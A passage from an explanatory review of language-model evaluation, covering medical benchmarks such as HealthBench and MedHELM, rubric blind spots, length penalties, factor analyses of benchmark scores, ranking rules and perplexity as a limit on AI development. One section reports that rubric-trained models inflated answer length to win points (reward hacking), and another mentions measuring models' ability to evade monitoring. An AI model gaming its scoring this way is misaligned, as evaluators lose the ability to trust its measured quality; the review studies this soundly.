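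It has 525 conversations, and OpenAI chose them partly because its own models found them hard. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third come from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses. These were the scores at launch, out of 100:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (using GPT-5.4) | 59.0 |
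| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the benchmark and its own model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers, so the company's lead needs independent confirmation. By November 2026, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) had reported scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6-sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5, both without extended reasoning. If the two sets of scores are comparable, general models caught up with the specialised product in about seven months.

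### MedHELM: from a list of tasks to a panel of judges

Like the original HELM, MedHELM began with a list of what to test. The researchers drafted 98 medical tasks in 21 subcategories and five broad categories, such as clinical decision support and administration. They then asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to assign each subcategory to a category, and 96.7% of the assignments matched the researchers' own. This shows that the categories make sense to clinicians. Because a list can be well organized but incomplete, the clinicians also rated its coverage 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments. The final version has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

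*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) began with 35 benchmarks. The published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), has 37, although 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each. A program can check the answers for 24 of the benchmarks. Most of these use exact matching, for example on exam questions or on whether to refer a patient to a hospice. Others compare billing codes with the correct ones, or run a database query the model has written and check the result.

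The other 13 require free text, such as a summary of a consultation or a reply to a patient. Three judge models rate each text from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the ratings are averaged into one score.

To test this panel, the researchers had 20 clinicians rate 56 texts on the same three dimensions. Of these texts, 31 were clinical notes and 25 were answers to patients' questions. The table gives the intraclass correlations:

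| | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Panel of three judge models | 0.47 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 |
| Other clinicians | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.36 |

The paper describes the panel as notably better than the alternatives, but the panel's lead over BERTScore is 0.03 on 56 texts, which could easily be chance. BERTScore also exceeded the agreement between clinicians, although it only measures how similar a text is to a reference, so exceeding that agreement is weak evidence of medical judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the panel's advantage over clinicians probably comes from greater consistency.

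A single agreement figure also can't show whether the panel's accuracy rating measures accuracy specifically. The clarity rating seems to add little, since the judges' averages ranged from 4.74 to 4.97 out of 5. Their completeness averages ranged from 3.39 to 3.82, which leaves more room to tell texts apart.

High clarity ratings may also distort comparisons between types of work. The nine models, all from 2024 and early 2025, scored 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes and 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. The paper attributes such differences partly to models' strength in producing language, but the scoring methods also differ. The panel scored all the note-writing benchmarks and none of the administrative ones, where an answer is usually right or wrong. A text with perfect clarity and moderate accuracy still gets a fairly good average from the panel, while a wrong referral decision gets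 0. Comparisons between models within a category are therefore more reliable than comparisons between categories.

MedHELM does not systematically test calibration, which accuracy did not predict in HELM. A hospital that wants to know when to trust a model's answer would have to add such a test. CRFM's *MedHELM* gives instructions for running the software locally and adding new tests.

### Whose standards the criteria follow

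Medical advice depends on where the patient lives. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. When Hisada and colleagues put it into Japanese, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. This answer scored 0.51 on directly translated criteria, because they required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised it for not suggesting aspirin. It scored 0.84 on criteria that Japanese physicians had adapted. Of 54 answers to this question from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, and 48 met the Japanese one.

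The original criterion was reasonable for a patient in Brazil, so the fault lies in translating it without adapting it. Rewording or adapting a criterion changed 17.7% of verdicts on identical answers, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded unchanged criteria again. The problem is hard to notice from a leaderboard because the ranking of the models stayed much the same, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82. Translated criteria may therefore be good enough for comparing models in Japan, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is safe for a Japanese patient.

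The Japanese physicians also found mistakes in the original criteria, and these made up more than a third of the problems they corrected. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first aid. In another conversation, advice to stop a medicine would both gain 7 points and lose 10.

*GAPS* (2025) objects more broadly that HealthBench gives no explicit evidence for its criteria or reasons for their weights. The best reply is an analysis of HealthBench Professional in *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes. After setting aside 150 non-clinical criteria, it found support in medical guidelines for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. Guidelines contradicted 28. A language model did most of the checking, so the paper lowers the figure to 86% to allow for errors. This supports the content of the criteria but not their weights. Guidelines may recommend calling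 an ambulance and noting the time, but they don't specify that one is worth twice as many points as the other. For the benchmark in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians linked each criterion that makes a medical claim to at least one source of evidence. They based the weights on clinical importance and the potential harm of an error.

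A related criticism is that a rubric can reflect one physician's view. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) proposes basing reference answers on systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, but its own rubrics are still drafts by a single author, and physicians haven't finished reviewing them. For HealthBench Professional, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds. Rubrics with several authors can still have problems if the authors don't reconcile their views, which is how Hisada and colleagues explain contradictions like the one about stopping a medicine.

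### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can only penalise mistakes that its authors anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by inserting a single medical error into each of a set of o3's answers, which were otherwise unchanged. They used 13 types of error, such as wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

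The judge then scored the original and altered answers separately with the same rubric. The most common result was a tie. The researchers measured the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.60. That would happen, for example, if the original scored higher in 30% of pairs, the altered answer scored higher in 10%, and the other 60% were ties.

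HealthBench Professional did little better than chance. Its rubrics average 2.2 criteria per conversation, compared with 11.5 in the HealthBench sample, so they cover fewer facts. Each rubric was reviewed more carefully, but that evidently doesn't make up for having so few criteria.

The rubrics were better at catching advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care, because physicians often write a criterion about that. Wrong doses were among the hardest errors to catch, although clinicians agreed that they mattered. A criterion that says only "recommends paracetamol" would miss a wrong dose. A physician can't list every wrong amount, but a criterion that states the correct dose would catch them all, if the physician thought to include it.

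Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added a criterion for each type of error, which caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but the judge also mistook real studies, especially recent ones, for invented ones. They also tried searching for evidence on every claim in an answer. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had checked the original answers for errors.

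Each answer contained one artificial error, so the results don't measure how often real answers contain such errors. But an answer can get a high HealthBench score even if it gives a dangerous dose.

### Longer answers and the length penalty

Most criteria test whether an answer contains something, so an answer that covers more ground has more chances to earn points. The MedHELM researchers criticise HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, risk-averse answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on rubric scores, its HealthBench answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. In the paper's main experiment, longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length made almost no difference to criteria that require something to be absent.

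This may help explain why physicians' own answers scored only 0.13 on HealthBench. When they worked from answers by GPT-4.1 and o3, they scored 0.48, about the same as the 0.49 the models scored alone. Physicians would be unlikely to fail a test of medicine that other physicians had written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI warned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

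HealthBench Professional has a length penalty. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the benchmark, an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 4,500 characters therefore loses 7.35 points. The penalty can change which length scores best. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating models, reports average rubric scores of 68 for its answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. If those are scores before the penalty, answers in the middle of each range would drop to about 66.5 and 63.7.

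The penalty also widens gaps between models. KMed-31B, a medical model, wrote about 4,400 characters per answer and scored 43.1 after adjustment, while GPT-5.6-sol wrote about 3,100 and scored 59.1. Reversing the adjustment gives scores of about 50 and 62, so the penalty increased the gap from about 12 points to 16.

Answers under 2,000 characters scored lowest in the *MDIA* data, averaging 47, so brevity alone doesn't earn a high score. But the formula doesn't distinguish a necessary warning from a repeated sentence of the same length. A judge would have to rate concision separately to tell them apart.

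### Do higher scores mean better care?

Some studies have asked physicians to judge answers directly, without a rubric for each conversation. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared 3,500 answers from models and other physicians. Among other qualities, they rated how helpful an answer would be for a health decision. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those from the other physicians and older models. The HealthBench results point in the same direction, but OpenAI ran both evaluations and doesn't report how closely the two sets of scores match.

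*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) provides independent evidence. Twelve physicians, who didn't know which system had written which answer, preferred general models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate. The study covered only five systems, too few to show how well benchmark scores predict physicians' preferences. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes that OpenAI created HealthBench, which could favour OpenAI's model on that part of the comparison.

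Physicians' opinions of an answer don't directly measure what happens to patients. The closest evidence is from a deployment by OpenAI and Penda Health, which Ravichandran and colleagues cite. Clinicians who used an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who worked without it. This comparison doesn't show whether a model with a higher HealthBench score would have prevented more errors. Testing that would require giving clinicians models with different scores and comparing their error rates and, ideally, their patients' recovery.

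## What separate scores add, and what is lost in combining them

HELM, the judge models, the checklists and the medical rubrics all give readers several scores instead of one. Extra scores cost money to produce and take effort to read, so they should add information that the first score lacked. Most readers eventually have to choose a model, so they combine the scores, either with a formula or in their heads.

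### How factor analysis works

Suppose 30 models take tests of maths, logic and spelling. If the models that do well in maths nearly always do well in logic too, the two tests may be measuring one underlying ability. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden abilities, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many tests. With one factor, it assumes that each score has two parts:

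score = loading × factor + error

The loading is how strongly a test depends on the factor. If all the scores are put on the same scale first, the square of the loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Here is an invented example:

| Test | Loading | Variance explained | Predicted correlation with maths |
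|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.9 | 81% | |
| Logic | 0.8 | 64% | 0.72 |
| Spelling | 0.3 | 9% | 0.27 |

The factor explains 51% of the variance on average. Suppose a grammar test is added that, like the spelling test, has a loading of 0.3. The correlation between the two tests should then be 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). If the observed correlation is 0.70, one factor can't explain it, and the analysis needs a second factor that spelling and grammar share.

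Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the next one, and so on. It is meant to account for all the variation, including random error, while factor analysis covers only the variation the tests share, so the percentages of variation explained by the two methods aren't directly comparable. Researchers using either method choose labels for the components or factors themselves, based on which tests go together.

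### One ability or several?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 HELM tasks. They used one score per task, so the study addresses whether the tasks differ and provides little evidence about HELM's seven metrics. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they called comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%), together explained 82% of the variance.

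A reader could therefore replace most of the 27 scores with three. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a few well-chosen tasks could replace dozens. Another possible interpretation, they say, is that HELM's designers wanted to cover many abilities but covered only three.

The three factors were far from interchangeable. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). BLOOM and GPT-NeoX scored highest on language modelling but had mediocre scores on the other two factors, which fits HELM's finding that how well a model predicted text was a poor guide to its accuracy on tasks.

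Twenty-nine language models are a very small sample for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where social scientists usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis used a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. It grouped the tasks in nearly the same way, although it used the same 29 language models.

Other studies found that a single dimension explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and truthfulness. The first principal component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component mostly reflected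 maths and programming, and the third mostly programming.

Much of this general component may come from the range of model sizes in the sample. If a sample runs from tiny models to huge ones, scores on almost any two tests will correlate highly, because the huge models do better on both. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

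*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examines the effect of model size using 19 difficult reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for size.

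Kearns then fitted a different model, which lets size influence the abilities and stretches out differences near the top and bottom of each test's range, where scores bunch together. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns credits the separation of size from ability, but a version that only stretched the scores gave almost the same result, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The stretching therefore seems to explain most of the change. The finding that one factor explains 72% depends partly on the language models and partly on how the researcher treated the scores.

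*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the same leaderboard and found both a strong general factor and useful differences beyond it. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but size made no clear difference to the factor specific to IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions that a program can check. That factor depended on training instead. Models set up for chat or instructions scored 1.82 units higher on it and 1.03 units lower on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries.

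Averaging the two benchmarks would hide much of that difference. The MuSR estimate was much less stable than the IFEval estimate, and the study compared existing models instead of training new ones, so it doesn't prove that instruction tuning damages this kind of reasoning.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A score labelled "safety" or "bias" can be another measure of general ability. In the data Burnell and colleagues used, accuracy on BBQ, HELM's test of social bias, correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. BBQ and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, both had very high loadings on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that models need to reason to avoid the tempting wrong answers in these tests.

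The 0.97 correlation depends heavily on two models, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor. No other model scored above 1.04, and two points that far from the rest can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. But the pattern isn't limited to these models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined a wide range of safety benchmarks and found that many correlated highly with general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

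The choice of score from a safety test also matters. Accuracy on BBQ added little to the results of the reasoning tests, but the separate stereotype score showed that the most accurate model was also the most biased toward stereotypes, a fault the reasoning tests had missed.

### Why a highly correlated score can still decide a choice

A correlation describes a whole group of models, but a buyer usually compares two or three similar ones. Suppose accuracy and robustness have a correlation of 0.95 across many models, and robustness scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Among models with the same accuracy, robustness still varies, with a standard deviation of

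15 × √(1 − 0.95²) = 4.7 points

The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of 4.7 × √2, or 6.6 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 45% of pairs with equal accuracy would differ by more than 5 points in robustness. The robustness score is nearly redundant for describing the whole group, but it could easily change which of two finalists is chosen.

The same reasoning applies to the 97% that Ruan and colleagues found. Most of the variation in their sample is between weak and strong models, which can be told apart without a detailed benchmark. The remaining 3% may contain much of what distinguishes the models on a shortlist.

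Rankings are also least dependable at the top. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by the general factor alone, after adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it was trained. The overall order stayed similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth remained there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there. They attribute this turnover to noise in the leaderboard, but some of it may reflect real skill, since the new ranking excludes by design any strength specific to one benchmark.

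### Mean win rate and the model that shouldn't matter

HELM's summary ranking uses the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats in each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. This avoids adding up scores on different scales, such as word overlap and exact match, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison.

In this invented example, X-Small is a smaller version of X-Large and slightly worse at everything:

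| Scenario | X-Large | Y | X-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| 2 | 80 | 84 | 72 |
| 3 | 60 | 63 | 55 |
| 4 | 78 | 68 | 74 |
| 5 | 66 | 58 | 61 |
| Mean win rate, all three models | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mean win rate without X-Small | 0.40 | 0.60 | |

With all three models, X-Large beats one of its two rivals on the first three scenarios and both on the last two, so its mean win rate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.70. Y beats both rivals on the first three scenarios and neither on the last two, for a rate of 0.60. Removing X-Small, the weakest model, puts Y in the lead, although no score for X-Large or Y has changed. This happens because X-Large beat X-Small on all five scenarios, while Y beat it on only three.

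Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that the top two models on HELM, text-davinci-002 and a large model from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included a smaller model, Cohere Medium. They expect such swaps to be common because developers often release several sizes of a model with similar strengths. A developer could exploit this to raise its own model's rank by submitting many slightly worse copies of it.

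Average win rates have two other weaknesses. First, a developer can raise a model's average by not reporting a bad score. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets averages 0.6, but its average rises to 0.9 if the developer leaves out the third result. Second, the ranking depends on how the benchmark groups datasets. Suppose one model wins on datasets 1 and 2, and another wins on datasets 3 and 4. They are tied, but if the benchmark merges the first two datasets into one scenario, the second model leads by two wins to one.

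### Fewer questions, more tasks

Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depends on the choice of scenarios and test items by redrawing each set at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats.

With a tenth of the items per scenario, the ranking of the models was nearly the same as with all the items. With 400 times fewer items, the models still fell into the same small groups. A few hundred items per scenario were enough to separate the models into groups of about two, and the full benchmark of 65,000 items separated them no more finely. Neighbouring models often swapped places even with every item included.

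The choice of scenarios was much less dependable, since a different but equally reasonable set of 16 could easily have produced another winner. Perlitz and colleagues call discussion of HELM's top model pointless. A good way to save money is therefore to use fewer questions in each scenario rather than dropping scenarios.

Flash-HELM, a shorter version of the HELM benchmark, first tests a model on a sample of 20 items and uses more only if the model appears to rank high enough for its exact place to matter. On seven new models, it came close to the full benchmark's ranking with up to 200 times less computation.

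This advice applies to overall rankings. An evaluator would learn almost nothing from 20 items about how often a model produces toxic text, which happened less than 1% of the time on some HELM scenarios.

### Arrow's theorem

The trouble with mean win rate is an instance of a general result that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for elections in 1950. For benchmarks, the scenarios are the voters and the models are the candidates. Each scenario ranks the models, and the benchmark turns these rankings into an overall one. We would want it to meet three conditions:

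- If every scenario ranks X above Y, the overall ranking should too.
- The order of X and Y should depend only on how the scenarios order those two, so adding or removing Z makes no difference.
- No single scenario should decide the whole ranking regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that with three or more models, no rule can meet all three conditions for every possible set of rankings. Mean win rate fails the second. Ranking models by majority vote between each pair would satisfy it, but sometimes produces no ranking at all:

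| Scenario | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three scenarios, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so each model loses to another.

The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. It doesn't apply to averaging the actual scores, because removing one model doesn't change another model's average. In the earlier example, X-Large averages 70.8 and Y averages 69.6 whether or not X-Small is included. But averaging requires the scores to be comparable. It counts ten points of ROUGE-2 the same as ten points of exam accuracy, although they are not the same amount of quality.

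Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested how serious these problems are in practice by measuring how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, and how much the overall ranking moves after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding weak models. Across 18 benchmarks, some based on scores and others on rankings, those with larger differences between tasks were also more sensitive to such changes.

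If every task orders the models in the same way, any sensible rule for combining the scores will reproduce that order. The more the orders differ between tasks, the more the combined ranking depends on the rule. A single ranking is therefore least stable when the separate scores add the most information.

### Four ways to choose

The housing office has four new candidates and three scores for each. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The calibration score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points.

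| | Accuracy | Accuracy with typos | Calibration | Average | Weighted 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 60 | 84 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| Model D | 80 | 76 | 75 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Model E | 78 | 70 | 92 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| Model F | 76 | 70 | 74 | 73.3 | 74.4 |

Model E has the highest average. If the office gives accuracy 60% of the weight, Model C ranks first. If it requires at least 75% accuracy with typos, only Model D qualifies. Each of these rules is defensible, and the scores alone don't determine which one the office should use.

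An equal average gives more weight to a quality that several metrics measure. On HELM, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, so averaging them with calibration would give three-quarters of the weight to nearly a single quality. Learning the weights from data may not help much, since CheckEval tried this and only two of 12 judges improved.

Averages and weighted sums let a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable when the metrics are speed and politeness, but much less so when an answer recommends a dangerous drug. Requiring a minimum score on a metric prevents this, but small scoring errors near the cut-off can change whether an answer passes. A minimum also requires scores that are accurate in absolute terms, and judge models often rank answers correctly but give them the wrong scores.

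A Pareto comparison uses no weights and removes a model only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This eliminates Model F, which is worse than Model D on all three scores, and leaves the other candidates. The method works best with few scores. If two models were equally likely to win on each of three unrelated metrics, one would beat the other on all three 25% of the time. With seven metrics, this falls to 1.6%. Real metrics are correlated, so one model beats another on every metric more often than that, but a comparison on many metrics will still rarely produce a single winner.

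For a choice like the office's, it makes sense to set thresholds for the failures it can't accept, then discard any model that another one beats on every score, and leave the weights until last, because they are easier to agree on when fewer models remain.

### What single numbers are good for

A single number makes it much easier to follow progress over time. Researchers replace benchmarks that become too easy, so an old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes a method that gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. The method can place all the models on one scale as long as shared models link the benchmarks, directly or through other benchmarks.

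By this measure, the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI also used the scale to estimate that better software cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year. That estimate would be hard to make from a table of separate benchmark scores.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to check whether progress has changed pace. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before. The paper dates the change to April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. A separate measure, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, also sped up in 2024, by 40% compared with 90% for the index.

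The difference between 40% and 90% illustrates an objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. Benchmark scores may show which of two models is better without showing how much better, because a small gain in score can be a huge gain in usefulness, or the reverse. If so, whether progress has "doubled" depends on the scale. Such an index can still rank models and may detect a change in the pace of progress, especially when another measure shows one at about the same time.

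Summary numbers can also help with forecasting. Ruan and colleagues used a few principal components to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models only. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods. Some of them first predict a summary number, such as the first principal component or a rating based on human votes, and then use it to predict performance on agent tasks.

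### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a single metric, perplexity, as a shared basis for limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Companies would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a related call for safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

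Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers usually track its logarithm, called "pretraining loss". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) calls it a good candidate for one of several tracking measures.

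Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

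| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Burnell and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in much weaker models, where instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning but worse text prediction.

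Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests a model that never uses the letter Z. If a model normally needs 3 bits per word, its perplexity is 2³ = 8. If one word in 200 contains a Z and now needs 30 bits, the average rises to 3.135 bits and the perplexity to about 8.8. The model would look worse, although it could still do nearly everything it did before.

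The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is in effect a set of separate scores, chosen to suit the decision they inform.

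The two sides may be closer than they appear. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues say the original post already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and they think a perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other proposals. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against using it as one of several limits, since a model would then have to stay within all of them.

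### Do people decide better with separate scores?

There is very little direct evidence on whether separate scores help anyone. Most studies of them test whether they match human ratings rather than whether they are helpful. A direct test would give some people a single score for each model and others separate scores, ask both groups to choose a model for a stated purpose, and compare how often each group chooses well. None of the systems discussed so far, from HELM to HealthBench, has a published test of this kind.

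Two small user studies come closest to testing whether separate scores help. Kim and colleagues (2024) built *EvalLM*, a tool in which people write their own criteria and a judge model scores outputs on each one. The 12 participants in their study examined twice as many outputs with the tool as when they evaluated by hand, and needed 59% fewer revisions to reach a prompt they were satisfied with. But the study compared the tool with manual evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the separate criteria helped or whether any automatic score would have done as well. The participants' satisfaction also doesn't show that their prompts were good.

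In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that turns their criteria into automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but as they graded, they added new criteria for kinds of failure they hadn't expected and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model produced. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

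This is a problem for any method that fixes its questions in advance, as most checklists and rubrics do. The housing office might begin with "Is the tone polite?", read 50 replies, and realise that the apology in every sentence annoys tenants, even though all the replies pass the original question. But if the office keeps adjusting its criteria while it compares two models, it may end up favouring the one it already likes. It could avoid both problems by grading a trial batch, revising the criteria, and then fixing them before scoring new outputs from both models.

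Separate scores have helped experts find faults. For example, GLM's poor style scores led them to find that it failed to stop writing. These experts were looking for something to fix, and a low score on a narrow question gave them a place to start. A manager choosing between two products has a different task and less time, and may find an average easier to use than a table of 98 numbers. A fairly inexpensive experiment could measure how many scores such a reader can use well.
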